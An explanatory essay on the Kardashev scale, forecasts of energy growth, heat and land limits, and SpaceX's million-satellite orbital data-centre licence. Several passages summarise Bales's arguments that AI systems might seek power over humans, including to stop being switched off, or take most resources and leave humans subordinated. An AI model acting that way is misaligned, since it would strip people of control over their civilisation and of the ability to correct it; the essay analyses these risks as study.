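# Growing into a Kardashev-scale civilisation with advanced AI, and the risk of being subordinated by it

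## The Kardashev scale, humanity's place on it, and what it would mean to be subordinated

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much energy they use each second. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published it in 1964 with three steps, which most people now take to mean a planet's worth of power, a star's worth and a galaxy's worth. For decades the scale was used mainly by astronomers looking for aliens and writers on the far future, who mostly assumed that humanity would need centuries or millennia to climb it. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) puts that assumption in doubt. If AI-run factories and robots could build more factories and robots without human labour, energy use could grow far faster than it ever has. The same machines would then do most of the civilisation's work and might come to make most of its decisions. Humans could end up subordinated, meaning that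 they would be alive and perhaps comfortable but would no longer decide the main course of their own civilisation.

### What Kardashev wanted to know

Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, traces the scale to a practical question that Kardashev, a radio astronomer, wanted to answer about how strong a radio signal from another civilisation would have to be for conventional radio telescopes to detect it. Kardashev considered a signal that spreads equally in all directions and so weakens with the square of the distance. A civilisation that could put about 4 × 10²⁶ watts into such a signal, roughly the whole output of the Sun, would be detectable. *The Kardashev scale*, an explainer from Space.com, describes Kardashev's five-page paper as mainly this calculation, and the same figure is the threshold for his second type. The types therefore separated civilisations that could broadcast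 across space from those that, like humanity, could only listen. Others in the Soviet Union also took the question seriously, and in May 1964 the Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory in Armenia hosted an all-Union conference on extraterrestrial civilisations, with Kardashev among the participants.

Kardashev's Type I civilisation had a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth" and used about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II could harness the energy of its star, for example with a Dyson sphere, the shell of solar collectors that the physicist Freeman Dyson had suggested in 1960. Type III had energy on the scale of its galaxy. The original Type I therefore described the Earth of 1964, not a goal for the future. Humanity passed that level long ago and now uses about five times as much power.

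The Type I of popular accounts comes from the American astronomer Carl Sagan. In *The Cosmic Connection* (1973) he proposed decimal steps, with Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 at 10¹⁷ and so on, which puts Type 2.0 at 10²⁶ and Type 3.0 at 10³⁶. Sagan wrote that neighbouring types differ by a factor of about ten billion. In Kardashev's own figures the first gap is a factor of 10¹⁴ and the second 10¹¹, so the even spacing required a new and much larger Type I. Ćirković (2016), in a review of the scale's first fifty years, says that Sagan's version agrees with Kardashev's to within a factor of ten, but this is true only of Type II.

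| Type | Kardashev, 1964 | Sagan, 1973 | Sagan's figure compared with Kardashev's |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 × 10¹² W | 10¹⁶ W | 2,500 times larger |
| II | 4 × 10²⁶ W | 10²⁶ W | 4 times smaller |
| III | 4 × 10³⁷ W | 10³⁶ W | 40 times smaller |

As Sagan worded it, the scale also counted only power for interstellar communication. Most later users dropped this restriction, and Sagan seems to have ignored it when he rated humanity at about 0.7, since that rating corresponds to 10¹³ watts, roughly all the power humanity then consumed.

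Writers have confused the two versions ever since. Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) credits Sagan's 10¹⁶ watts to Kardashev. The physicist Michio Kaku, whom Nielsen quotes, defines a Type I civilisation as one that uses all the sunlight striking its planet. For Earth that is 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts on Ćirković's figure, 17 times Sagan's threshold. Type II is also ambiguous, because most stars in the galaxy are dimmer than the Sun, and "the energy of its own star" could mean very different amounts. From here on, Type I means Sagan's 10¹⁶ watts, and a star's energy means the Sun's actual output.

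### Nine doublings and forty-four

Sagan published no equation, but his steps amount to one:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the civilisation's power use in watts. Subtracting 6 puts the zero of the scale at a million watts, and dividing by 10 makes each whole step a factor of ten billion. Humanity today uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, a round figure slightly above the 1.77 × 10¹³ that Ćirković gives for 2012. The logarithm of 2 × 10¹³ is 13.30, so K is (13.30 − 6)/10, or 0.73. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, for which K is 2.06.

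The Kardashev scale is logarithmic, so humanity would have to multiply its power use by 500 to go from its current rating of 0.73 to 1, or Type I. Each doubling of power use adds 0.03 to the rating, K. Nine doublings multiply power use by 512, so Type I is about nine doublings away. The Sun's full output is 1.9 × 10¹³ times present use, or about 44 doublings.

Using 1.8 × 10¹³ watts for present consumption would shift these counts by less than a fifth of a doubling, so there is little reason to argue over them. People who give different dates for Type I or Type II mainly disagree about the doubling time, the number of years energy use takes to double. Multiplying it by nine gives the years until Type I, and by 44 the years until Type II.

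| Growth in power use | Doubling time | Time to Type I | Time to the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | 620 years | 3,100 years |
| 2.3% a year | 30 years | 270 years | 1,300 years |
| 4% a year | 18 years | 160 years | 780 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 9 years | 44 years |

Kardashev's own estimates show how much the timeline depends on the assumed growth rate. In 1964 he assumed that humanity's energy use would grow by 1% a year and found that it would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and the galaxy's in 5,800. In his chapter for Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), a Soviet collection first published in Russian in 1969, he changed only the growth rate, to 4%, which shortened the times to 800 and 1,500 years.

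The 2.3% in the table is the average growth that Nielsen reported for the decade before 2014. The last row is hypothetical and represents the kind of growth people have in mind when they discuss self-replicating machinery, a set of machines that together can make all the parts of another such set. Forecasts that give a date for reaching Type I, such as the one by Jonathan Jiang of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and colleagues reported in Centauri Dreams, extrapolate from much slower growth.

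Steady doubling also matters for the question of control. Ten doublings before using the Sun's full output, a civilisation would be using about a thousandth of it. It would then have about 700 years to see what is coming and argue about it if its energy use grew by 1% a year, but only ten years if it doubled every year.

Kardashev did not think that any doubling time could last forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so after a time t a civilisation can have reached at most a sphere of radius ct, where c is the speed of light. Even if it converted all the matter it met at the edge of that sphere into energy, its power could not exceed 4π(ct)²ρc³, where ρ is the average density of matter in the region. This limit grows with the square of time, so exponential growth would eventually exceed it. Kardashev therefore called exponential growth "a transient phase" and estimated that humanity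 had about another thousand years of it. He did not regard slower growth after that as decay, since a civilisation that kept learning at a constant rate seemed to him perfectly viable. The argument applies to expansion among the stars. It does not rule out the 44 doublings, because light takes only eight minutes to get from the Sun to the Earth.

### What the wattage leaves out

Sagan's formula calculates a civilisation's Kardashev rating, K, from its power use alone. K does not depend on what the power is used for or who benefits, so a civilisation of machines with no humans in it would rate as high as a human one that used the same amount of power.

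Kardashev's definition of a civilisation is equally broad. In the 1969 chapter he defined an advanced civilisation as "a highly stable state of matter" that can acquire, analyse and apply information to learn as much as possible about its surroundings and itself, and to survive. He adapted this from a definition of life that referred to information held in molecules, but deliberately left out the molecules because he saw no need to specify how a civilisation stores its information. He also thought nobody could yet say how many organisms an advanced civilisation would contain or how it would organise them. A network of computers that maintained itself and kept learning would satisfy the definition.

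Ćirković uses two examples from fiction to show how poorly power use can reflect a civilisation's achievements. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, people have copied their minds into small, extremely efficient computers. They have advanced science and could carry out engineering on an astronomical scale, but they see no reason to, and they use so little energy that the scale would place them near the bottom. In the film *Forbidden Planet*, an extinct race called the Krell has left behind an underground machine of some 33,000 cubic kilometres, whose power puts it above Type I and possibly near Type II. The Krell vanished 200,000 years ago, but an astronomer who measured the machine's output would still record an advanced civilisation there.

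Ćirković reviews several alternatives to the Kardashev scale. Kecskes sorted civilisations by where they live, from planets to interstellar space, to avoid assuming that bigger is better. The astrophysicist John Barrow ranked them by the smallest things they can manipulate, from building materials through genes and atoms down to the structure of space and time. Galántai wanted to rank them by the size of catastrophe they could survive. These schemes correct the emphasis on size to some degree, but they are no better than Kardashev's for distinguishing a human civilisation from one that has dispensed with humans, since machines could rearrange atoms and survive asteroid impacts without doing so for anyone's benefit.

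Ćirković defends the Kardashev scale as a rule of thumb for planning searches, where what matters is whether a civilisation can be detected. Nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as waste heat, which astronomers can detect from far away without knowing what the energy was used for. This defence is convincing for astronomy, where finding a machine civilisation would be a triumph even if it had displaced its makers. But it does not extend to people who treat the scale as a ladder for humanity to climb, because anyone choosing a future has to ask what the power is for. Elon Musk treats the scale this way when he presents SpaceX's planned data-centre satellites as a step up it.

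### Power over and power to

That question concerns power in the political sense. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes two meanings of the word. One party has *power over* another to the extent that it can get the other to do things it would not otherwise do. A party's *power to* depends on how broad a range of actions it can take. Bales is mainly interested in people's power to build a good life by finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things they consider worthwhile.

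Illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination, always has a loser, because someone must be under the dominator's control. Legitimate power over others need not harm anyone. A good basketball coach, for example, tells the players what to do, with their consent and for their benefit. "Power to" need not have a loser either. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and gain a lot of this power, while the patients who recover also gain some.

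Bales lists energy technology among the things that help many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, so a climb up the Kardashev scale gives whoever controls the new energy more "power to". In itself, this takes nothing from anyone else. Even if AI systems gain enormous "power to", humans won't necessarily lose power, because the claim that power always comes at someone's expense is about "power over".

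Bales thinks two better arguments remain. In the first, AI systems wanting power to achieve their goals might seek power over humans, to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off or building a rival. This argument works only if the systems are strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their labour or fear their resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone, and it may not exist. The argument also works best if force serves the systems better than trade, which is far from certain, since trade is often an easier way to get work out of people and keep the peace with them.

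The other argument is that AI systems could deprive humans of energy, land and materials without coercing them, because these resources are limited and what one party takes another cannot have. How much the systems would take depends on the scope of their goals. A system whose goal is to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as it can, with no time limit, could always use more energy. For growth on the scale of a planet or a star, this argument is the more worrying one, because it still applies when AI systems are so capable that humans have nothing to offer them and no way to threaten them.

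Bales distinguishes three conditions humans might face: domination, incapacitation (losing the ability to build decent lives) and disenfranchisement (losing influence over the shape of civilisation). Subordination is closest to disenfranchisement. Subordinated humans no longer decide the main course of their civilisation, whether or not they live well.

Suppose humans keep the Earth and 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times what they use now, while AI systems run a swarm of collectors around the Sun and use the rest of its output. People on Earth have more power to travel, study, build and raise children than any earlier generation had. But they have only one part in 38 billion of the energy, and no power over the machines that control the rest. Even a unanimous human vote would not stop the collectors or change what they are used for, while the machines could shade the Earth if they chose. Bales discusses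 a view, which goes back to the philosopher Philip Pettit, that the ability to control others arbitrarily amounts to domination even if nobody exercises it. The solar system's K value would be 2.06 whether humans or AI systems directed the collectors.

Bales considers a larger version of the case, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He suggests this could happen if the systems had some minimal concern for people, or if humans held weapons destructive enough to make the Earth not worth fighting over. He leaves partly open whether humanity would have lost anything that matters, since it could still run a flourishing society of its own. He adds that if the AI systems had moral status and far outnumbered humans, it might even be just for them to have a larger say once they existed, but it would not follow that humans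 should want to create that situation.

In 2024, Bales guessed that AI systems would not seek power insatiably and called the existing arguments for radical disempowerment speculative. But humans could be subordinated even if AI never tried to seize power. Bales mentions and sets aside two other ways this could happen: a small group of people could use AI to disempower everyone else, or AI could make the world too complex for humans to understand well enough to steer. A civilisation's energy supply could grow under any of these outcomes, or with humans still in charge.

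Any plan for growth on this scale therefore raises two questions. The first is how much power the civilisation would use and how fast it would reach that level, which can be expressed in watts and a doubling time. The second is who decides what the energy is for, which depends on which people, if any, could still stop or redirect the project once it was under way.

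## Forecasts from present energy growth, and the limits of heat and land

If AI makes little difference to how fast people can build power stations, when humanity reaches Type I depends on how energy use has grown so far and how long that growth can last. Extrapolations of past growth give dates from 2271 to several thousand years from now.

### Four forecasts

Jonathan Jiang and colleagues project that humanity will reach 10¹⁶ watts in 2371, a date they consider optimistic but achievable. Getting there from 1.9 × 10¹³ watts in 2018 takes average growth of 1.8% a year, or a doubling every 39 years. According to Centauri Dreams, they projected fossil fuels, nuclear power and renewables separately because they considered a single exponential curve too simple and somewhat optimistic. They allowed for past constraints on each source and for the outlooks of the International Energy Agency and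 the UN climate convention. They think the world needs a major switch of energy sources, especially in the 2030s, and accept that growth could stop or even reverse for a while.

In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) simply extended the growth rate since 1975 and reached Type I around 2500. Their date may be later than the 2371 from Jiang's group largely because they set a higher threshold. They define K relative to the Sun's actual output, so K = 1 means a ten-billionth of that output, or 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, nearly four times Sagan's threshold. On this scale, humanity's 19.6 terawatts (trillion watts) in 2021 rate 0.67, and all the sunlight that strikes the Earth rates 1.066. They treat both 1 and 1.066 as Type I. Reaching one or the other around 2500 implies growth of between 1.6% and 1.9% a year. At those rates humanity would pass Sagan's threshold between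 about 2350 and 2415, a range that includes the date from Jiang's group.

Jiang has since brought his own date forward by a century. *From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025) fits an exponential curve to renewable energy, which grows by about 4% a year in the model, and combines it with nuclear power growing by either 1.04% or 1.57% a year. With the faster nuclear growth, the paper projects that humanity will reach 2.03 × 10¹⁷ watts in 2271 but will not reach 10¹⁶ watts until 2636. This is impossible, because rising energy use must pass the lower mark first. Jiang and Das attribute the early date to a higher growth rate, but both runs used the same rate, so 2271 deserves little weight. Even without this problem, renewables would have to keep growing at their present rate for two and a half centuries, long after they had replaced all fossil fuels.

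Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, used machine learning to make a nearer-term forecast. They trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on data from 66 countries covering economic output, population, cities and climate. Economic output had the most influence, more than six times that of population, which came second. They then fed in official projections for 42 countries and used a separate statistical model to estimate those countries' share of world energy use. They forecast world energy use of 928 to 940 exajoules a year in 2060 (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), or about 3 × 10¹³ watts and a K of 0.7474. That is growth of about 1.1% a year, less than half the 2.43% they report for 1965 to 2020.

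Zhang and colleagues conclude that reaching Type I may take millennia on the present course, because energy use in their forecast rises in roughly a straight line, by about 8.5 exajoules a year. At that rate, humanity would need about 37,000 years to reach Type I, compared with 550 years if energy use kept growing by 1.1% a year. Whether the estimate is millennia or centuries therefore depends mostly on whether growth stays proportional to the amount of energy people already use.

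The record to 2020 favours proportional growth, but that growth may not continue. A random forest is poorly suited to settling whether it will, because it averages the cases it was trained on and has trouble with values outside their range. Zhang and colleagues tested one break with the past by supposing that nuclear fusion would arrive around 2060 and raise the K value as much as the Second Industrial Revolution did. This raised the forecast for 2100 from 3.4 × 10¹³ to 5.2 × 10¹³ watts, about 1/190 of the Type I level.

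### Waste heat

The source of a growing economy's energy determines which physical limit it reaches, but extrapolations of total energy use ignore the source. Fusion and fission release heat that the Earth would not otherwise have to shed, as does sunlight that would have missed the Earth but is collected in space and beamed down. A Type I economy using 10¹⁶ watts from these sources would add about 20 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. That is about five times the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which traps a little under 4 watts per square metre, and it would add to any greenhouse warming. Present energy use adds only 0.04 watts per square metre.

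The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. It now absorbs and radiates about 240 watts per square metre. To radiate 260, it would have to warm by roughly 5 °C, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the warmer air would add to that. A sunshade in space, which Vidal and colleagues mention as a way for a civilisation to control the starlight reaching its planet, could in principle cancel the warming. It would have to remove about 8% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs and keep working for as long as the power stations ran.

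On his blog, Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy extends steady growth in energy use until the results become absurd. He assumes growth of 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten each century and is lower than the 2.9% average for the United States since 1650. After 400 years, humanity would use as much power as the Earth absorbs from sunlight. If that power came from fusion, the planet would have to radiate twice as much heat as now. Its surface would be about 50 °C hotter, because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature. After 1,350 years, energy use would equal the Sun's output. Producing that much power on Earth would make the planet's surface hotter than the Sun's, because the same power would have to escape through a much smaller area. Murphy's starting figure of 12 terawatts is out of date, but starting from 20 would make these dates only about 20 years earlier.

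Murphy does not offer this as a forecast. He calls his own assumptions deeply flawed and expects growth to slow as population levels off. His calculation does show that energy use on the Earth's surface cannot keep growing at anything like past rates for more than a few centuries. He also concludes that economic growth must then end, but that requires a further argument about how much more value people can produce without using more energy.

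### Sunlight and land

Solar panels on the ground largely avoid the heat problem, because sunlight that falls on dark soil or the sea turns into heat anyway. A panel converts about a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity, which turns into heat a little later wherever someone uses it, so the total heat hardly changes.

Bright ground is an exception. If desert sand reflects 35% of the sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, the panel absorbs an extra 25%, more than the 20% it delivers as electricity. Vidal and colleagues expect solar fields covering thousands of square kilometres to be much darker than most natural surfaces, and list them among the features a powerful enough telescope might detect on another planet. For an economy near Type I, where the panels are placed would affect the climate.

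The main constraint on solar panels is space. Averaged over night, weather and seasons, about 180 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the Earth's surface, so a panel with 20% efficiency yields 36 watts per square metre. At that rate, generating 10¹⁶ watts of electricity would take about 280 million square kilometres of panels, nearly twice the Earth's land area of 149 million. Panels twice as efficient would still need almost all the land. Murphy's estimate is higher because he does not subtract the sunlight that the air absorbs, but he still gets only 7,000 terawatts from covering all the land, 70% of Type I.

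Farms cover 9.5% of the Earth's surface and towns 0.2%, according to *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024). The panels would need about six times the area of all the world's farmland. Floating panels would take up less land but would shade the sea. Wind, hydroelectric power and biomass draw on the same sunlight, and Murphy estimates that tides and geothermal heat could supply only a few terawatts each.

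A full Type I economy on the ground would have to take sunlight from crops, forests and oceans, or else heat the planet by several degrees. A smaller target would be much less disruptive. Panels on a tenth of the land would supply about 5 × 10¹⁴ watts. Fusion or fission could supply another 5 × 10¹⁴ if people accepted 1 watt per square metre of waste heat, about a quarter of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The total would be 50 times present use, or a K of 0.9. Most of the conflict with farmland and ecosystems comes from the remaining tenfold increase to Type I. Moving energy-intensive work off the planet, as SpaceX proposes to do with computing, would avoid the limits on both heat and land.

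If energy use grew by 1.8% a year, waste heat would match the warming effect of doubling carbon dioxide about 90 years before civilisation reached Type I. During those three generations, farmers, voters and governments could fight over land and temperature in courts and parliaments much like today's.

### Ten versions of the next thousand years

None of these forecasts covers who governs. Haqq-Misra and colleagues included politics in their ten scenarios for the Earth a thousand years from now, which they built as examples of what technology around other stars might look like from a distance.

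The researchers began with two lists of possibilities, one for society and one for technology. The first covered whether the economy has scarcity, whether one, few, all or none rule, and whether the social order is hierarchical or more equal. The second included how far technology overlaps with living nature, where in space most of it sits, and whether machines act without a human in the loop. The lists allow 16 and 360 combinations, or 5,760 together. The researchers then removed contradictory combinations, such as a single ruler and an egalitarian society. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pairing, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers made the final judgements. This left three kinds of society and eleven of technology. The researchers then checked which of these fitted together and merged similar cases, leaving ten cases.

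Claude also drafted a description of each world, which the researchers corrected and extended. They worked out where people would live, how they would meet needs such as food and protection, and what technology this would require. A follow-up by Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024), also titled *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, adds a description of how far each civilisation can reach for resources.

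| Scenario | Energy use compared with today | Growth at the end of the period | Territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | one twentieth | none, after a collapse | Earth |
| Restoration | half | none, after a collapse | Earth |
| Golden Age | 1.3 times | none | Venus to Neptune |
| Ouroboros | 3 times, before its next collapse | alternates between growth and collapse | Earth and Moon |
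| Big Brother is Watching | 3 times | 0.12% a year | Venus to Neptune |
| Out of Eden | 3 times | none | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind |
| Transhumanism | 5 times | none | Venus to the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune |
| Wild West | 13 times | 0.26% a year | Earth to the asteroid belt |
| Sword of Damocles | 33 times | 0.35% a year | Venus to the Kuiper Belt |
| Deus Ex Machina | 17,000 times | 0.98% a year | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind |

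Four of the ten civilisations are still growing after a thousand years, and only Deus Ex Machina has passed Type I. It uses about 3 × 10¹⁷ watts, which gives it a K of 1.15. In this scenario, sentient AI emerges, leaves the Earth, transforms the whole surface of Mars and Venus, and builds huge structures across the solar system. It leaves behind technology that frees the remaining humans from scarcity without polluting the planet. These people are well off but subordinated, since the AI controls almost all the energy and everywhere except the Earth. The researchers still classify this future as "rule by all".

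AI governs only in Deus Ex Machina, but it has a smaller role in several other scenarios. In Wild West, Golden Age and Sword of Damocles, AI runs the asteroid mines but humans remain in charge. The oligarchs of Ouroboros came to power after an AI catastrophe. In Out of Eden, opponents of technology have restored the Earth to a pristine state, while technology's supporters have spread through space and use autonomous systems for science.

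Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out that their one case of rapid growth is driven by AI, and infer that such growth is not an inherent feature of human futures. Their way of calculating energy use weakens this inference. They multiplied each population by 75 gigajoules per person per year, which is close to today's world average and which they consider enough for a good life. Because they hold this figure fixed, no civilisation can reach Type I with fewer than about 4 trillion people. The figure is even less suitable for machines, yet they also apply it to the 200 trillion inhabitants of Deus Ex Machina, presumably almost all AI. They describe that scenario's solar collectors as capturing a large fraction of the Sun's energy, but its total energy use comes to about a billionth of the Sun's output.

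Even this "rapid" growth rate is less than half that of recent decades, and lower than the forecasts by Jiang's group and by Vidal and colleagues imply.

The researchers assign no probabilities to their ten scenarios, so the four that show growth do not imply a 40% chance of it. They assumed from the start that humans have survived, which excludes extinction by AI. They also judged AI-led expansion compatible only with an egalitarian society free of scarcity, so no scenario shows a dictator or a small elite spreading through the solar system with autonomous machines.

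### Spreading out without climbing, and stopping

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis treat a civilisation's energy use and its spatial reach separately, although people often assume that a civilisation climbing the Kardashev scale takes more space because it needs more energy. A civilisation can extend its reach while its energy use stays level, which they call exploration, or use more energy within the same space, which they call exploitation. Most real paths would mix the two. Energy use stays below Type I in nine of the ten scenarios, yet five of those nine civilisations reach at least as far as Neptune, including Golden Age, which uses 1.3 times today's energy.

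Territory here means the region a civilisation can draw resources from, whether or not anyone lives there, so a large territory need not be very demanding. The distinction between territory and energy use still matters for control, because a group with modest power stations but a wide reach could claim the asteroids or the surface of Mercury long before its K value became unusual.

Waste heat gives a civilisation a reason to spread out first. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis cite an estimate by Balbi and Lingam that energy growth of 1% a year would make the Earth uninhabitable in about a thousand years. They say this holds for any energy source, which overlooks that using sunlight the Earth already absorbs adds no extra heat. But at that growth rate, energy use would exceed the available sunlight before the thousand years were up. They suggest putting heavy industry on an uninhabited world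 such as Mercury.

They also describe the opposite course, in which the energy demands of computing grow exponentially, the Earth heats up, and its inhabitants turn it into a fusion-powered machine before consuming the mass of the Sun. They think this would require complete unification and centralisation, since somebody would have to sacrifice the biosphere on behalf of everyone. It is the fastest route up the Kardashev scale that they consider, and the one people would be least able to refuse.

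AI could raise or lower energy use. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis suggest that it might increase efficiency so quickly that a civilisation could keep developing without an exponentially growing energy supply. Vidal and colleagues, in the 2026 review, recall the paradox that the economist William Stanley Jevons described in the nineteenth century, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more energy because each unit does more for them. Which effect is larger depends on whether demand for computing has a limit, as demand for home heating and food does. Demand from an AI system with open-ended goals may have no limit.

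Kardashev wrote in 1964 that he saw no reason for growth in energy use to slow substantially. Haqq-Misra and colleagues reply that he never connected energy with what people need, and they call his projection a myth of "inevitable growth". Later data give them some support: a projection from 1975 used the 7% annual growth then visible in the data, and growth has since fallen to around 2%. Their point about needs is even stronger. Divided among 10 billion people, Type I power would be a million watts each, over 400 times the 75 gigajoules a year that Haqq-Misra and colleagues consider enough. It is hard to see how people could use that much in their own homes and towns. A civilisation that reaches Type I is likely to be using the power for something other than households, such as enormous amounts of computing.

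Humanity could therefore stop well short of Type I and live well, but everyone able to build power stations or reach space would have to stop. Suppose a group with 1% of the world's energy supply keeps growing its supply by 1% a year while the rest of humanity holds its own use steady. The group catches up with all the others combined after about 460 years, so they have plenty of time to object. If its supply doubles every year, it catches up in less than seven years.

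## SpaceX's licence for a million data-centre satellites

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites that use radio, gave the rocket company SpaceX permission to put up to a million satellites into Earth orbit. Each would carry a rack of AI computers and run on sunlight. SpaceX calls the network Starmind and describes it as a first step towards a Type II civilisation. Unlike most plans that invoke the Kardashev scale, Starmind has a published design, a factory under construction and legal deadlines, so anyone can check that claim with arithmetic.

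### The application and the order

SpaceX applied for the licence on 30 January 2026, calling the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) repeated the phrase on 4 February when it invited public comments. The company asked for orbits between 500 and 2,000 km up, some at 30 degrees to the equator and others sun-synchronous. A sun-synchronous orbit passes close to the poles and keeps the same angle to the Sun all year, so a satellite in the right one stays in almost constant sunlight. SpaceX also asked the FCC to exempt it from the usual deployment deadlines and from the bond that an operator forfeits if it fails to deploy.

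The FCC set deadlines anyway, though generous ones. Its order, DA 26-1273, requires one working satellite by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full network by 2040, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). Missing them would invalidate the authorisation. The FCC normally allows six years for half of a network and nine for all of it, but SpaceX has twelve and fourteen. The licence runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working. If that happens in 2027, the licence will expire in 2042, two years after the deadline for the full network.

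The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris below 600 km, where drag from the thin upper air pulls a dead satellite down within a few years. Above that height, a dead satellite can stay in orbit for decades or centuries. SpaceX wanted the option of moving old satellites from these higher orbits into graveyard orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead of burning them up in the atmosphere, but the FCC found SpaceX's evidence insufficient.

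Reports differ on what follows from this. International Business Times UK says that SpaceX must file a final debris plan before it deploys any satellite above 600 km. A Russian report, *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), says that SpaceX needs further approval only for satellites that it does not intend to burn up. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed in March, includes a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, the lowest of which fly at 686 km. If the stricter account is right, SpaceX cannot yet launch any of them. Its earliest satellites may avoid this restriction, since TechSpot (2026) says the first design will operate at 600 km.

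### How an orbital data centre works

The Miami Herald reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, told investors an AI satellite would be simpler to build than one of the company's Starlink internet satellites. He describes it as little more than solar cells, a radiator and some laser links. The solar cells power the chips, which turn nearly all of that power into heat that the radiator releases into space. Lasers carry the chips' results to Starlink satellites, which pass them on to the ground.

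Press reports of one satellite's power range from 120 to 275 kilowatts, mostly because the design changed. The version SpaceX unveiled in June, AI1, had panels rated at 150 kW and supplied its computers with 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak, according to Quartz (2026). By October the satellite had grown, and Musk said its panels would produce more than 250 kW, about 20% more than those of the International Space Station.

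Sources still disagree on whether 250 kW is a peak or an average. *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (2026) treats it as the peak, reached with help from batteries, and gives an average of 160 to 210 kW. Naked Science's *SpaceX рассказала, как будут устроены ее дата-центры на орбите*, which follows an October talk by SpaceX vice-president Michael Nicolls, treats it as the average and gives a peak of 275 kW.

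The lower average is more plausible for the whole fleet. Panels rated at little more than 250 kW can sustain that output only in unbroken sunlight, which about half of the satellites in the March layout would have. The rest, on the 30-degree orbits, would spend roughly a third of the time in the Earth's shadow, which would lower their average to about 170 kW. A million satellites would then average around 0.21 terawatts (TW), so the round figure of 0.25 TW is better read as the network's full capacity.

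| | June 2026 design | October 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Wingspan | 70 m | 75 m |
| Average power for computing | 120 kW | 160–210 kW, or 250 kW |
| Peak power | 150 kW | 250 kW, or 275 kW |
| Mass | about 2 tonnes | up to 4 tonnes |
| Panel area | 600 m² | 1,000 m² |
| Radiator area | 110 m² | 230 m² |

The panel areas follow from SpaceX's figure of 250 watts per square metre. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so the panels would be 18% efficient, which is ordinary for silicon. Panels in orbit produce more than panels on the ground because they avoid night, cloud and air. A panel of similar quality on the Earth's surface averages about 36 watts per square metre, a seventh as much. Starmind's panels would cover 1,000 square kilometres in total, compared with about 7,000 for a solar farm on the ground with the same average output.

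Cooling is harder, because in a vacuum no air or water can carry heat away and the satellite has to radiate it. A perfect radiator sheds σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 97 °C, which Naked Science reports as Musk's target for chips in space, T is 370 and each square metre sheds about 1,060 watts. Shedding 250 kW therefore takes 235 square metres of radiating surface, close to the 230 that Naked Science gives. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’* (2026) gives the area of the June radiator, which would grow to 229 square metres if it expanded in proportion to average power, from 120 to 250 kW.

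A flat panel that radiates from both faces needs only half that area at the same temperature, or could use the full 230 square metres and run at about 40 °C. Real radiators need some margin, because no coating is perfect and the Earth warms them. SpaceX wants chips that tolerate heat because the power a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Raising the radiator from 47 °C to 97 °C cuts the area it needs by 44%. SpaceX's project page, *Starmind*, claims that doing without chillers and fans will reduce the power used for cooling by an order of magnitude. The claim is reasonable for electricity use, but the radiator adds weight that a rocket has to lift.

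Each satellite would hold about one rack of 72 Nvidia processors. According to ETN's *Muskin hullussa visiossa AI-datakeskukset kommunikoivat 10 terabitin laserlinkeillä*, about ten satellites would fly close together as a cluster, connected by laser links of around 10 terabits a second instead of a data centre's optical fibre. A cluster's roughly 720 processors would be plenty for answering users' requests, but training the largest AI models takes many thousands of processors that exchange data constantly, and spreading this work over a hundred moving clusters would be much more difficult. ETN also lists radiation, which damages chips, among the unsolved engineering problems.

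### A small step and a lot of rockets

Starmind is a "first step" in the loose sense that would apply to any solar panel in space. At full capacity it would use 0.25 TW, a little over 1% of the 20 TW that humanity uses now. This would raise humanity's K value by about 0.0005, as much as ordinary growth of 1.8% a year adds in eight months. The Sun's output is more than 10¹⁵ times larger than 0.25 TW, and Starmind would have to double about fifty times to match it.

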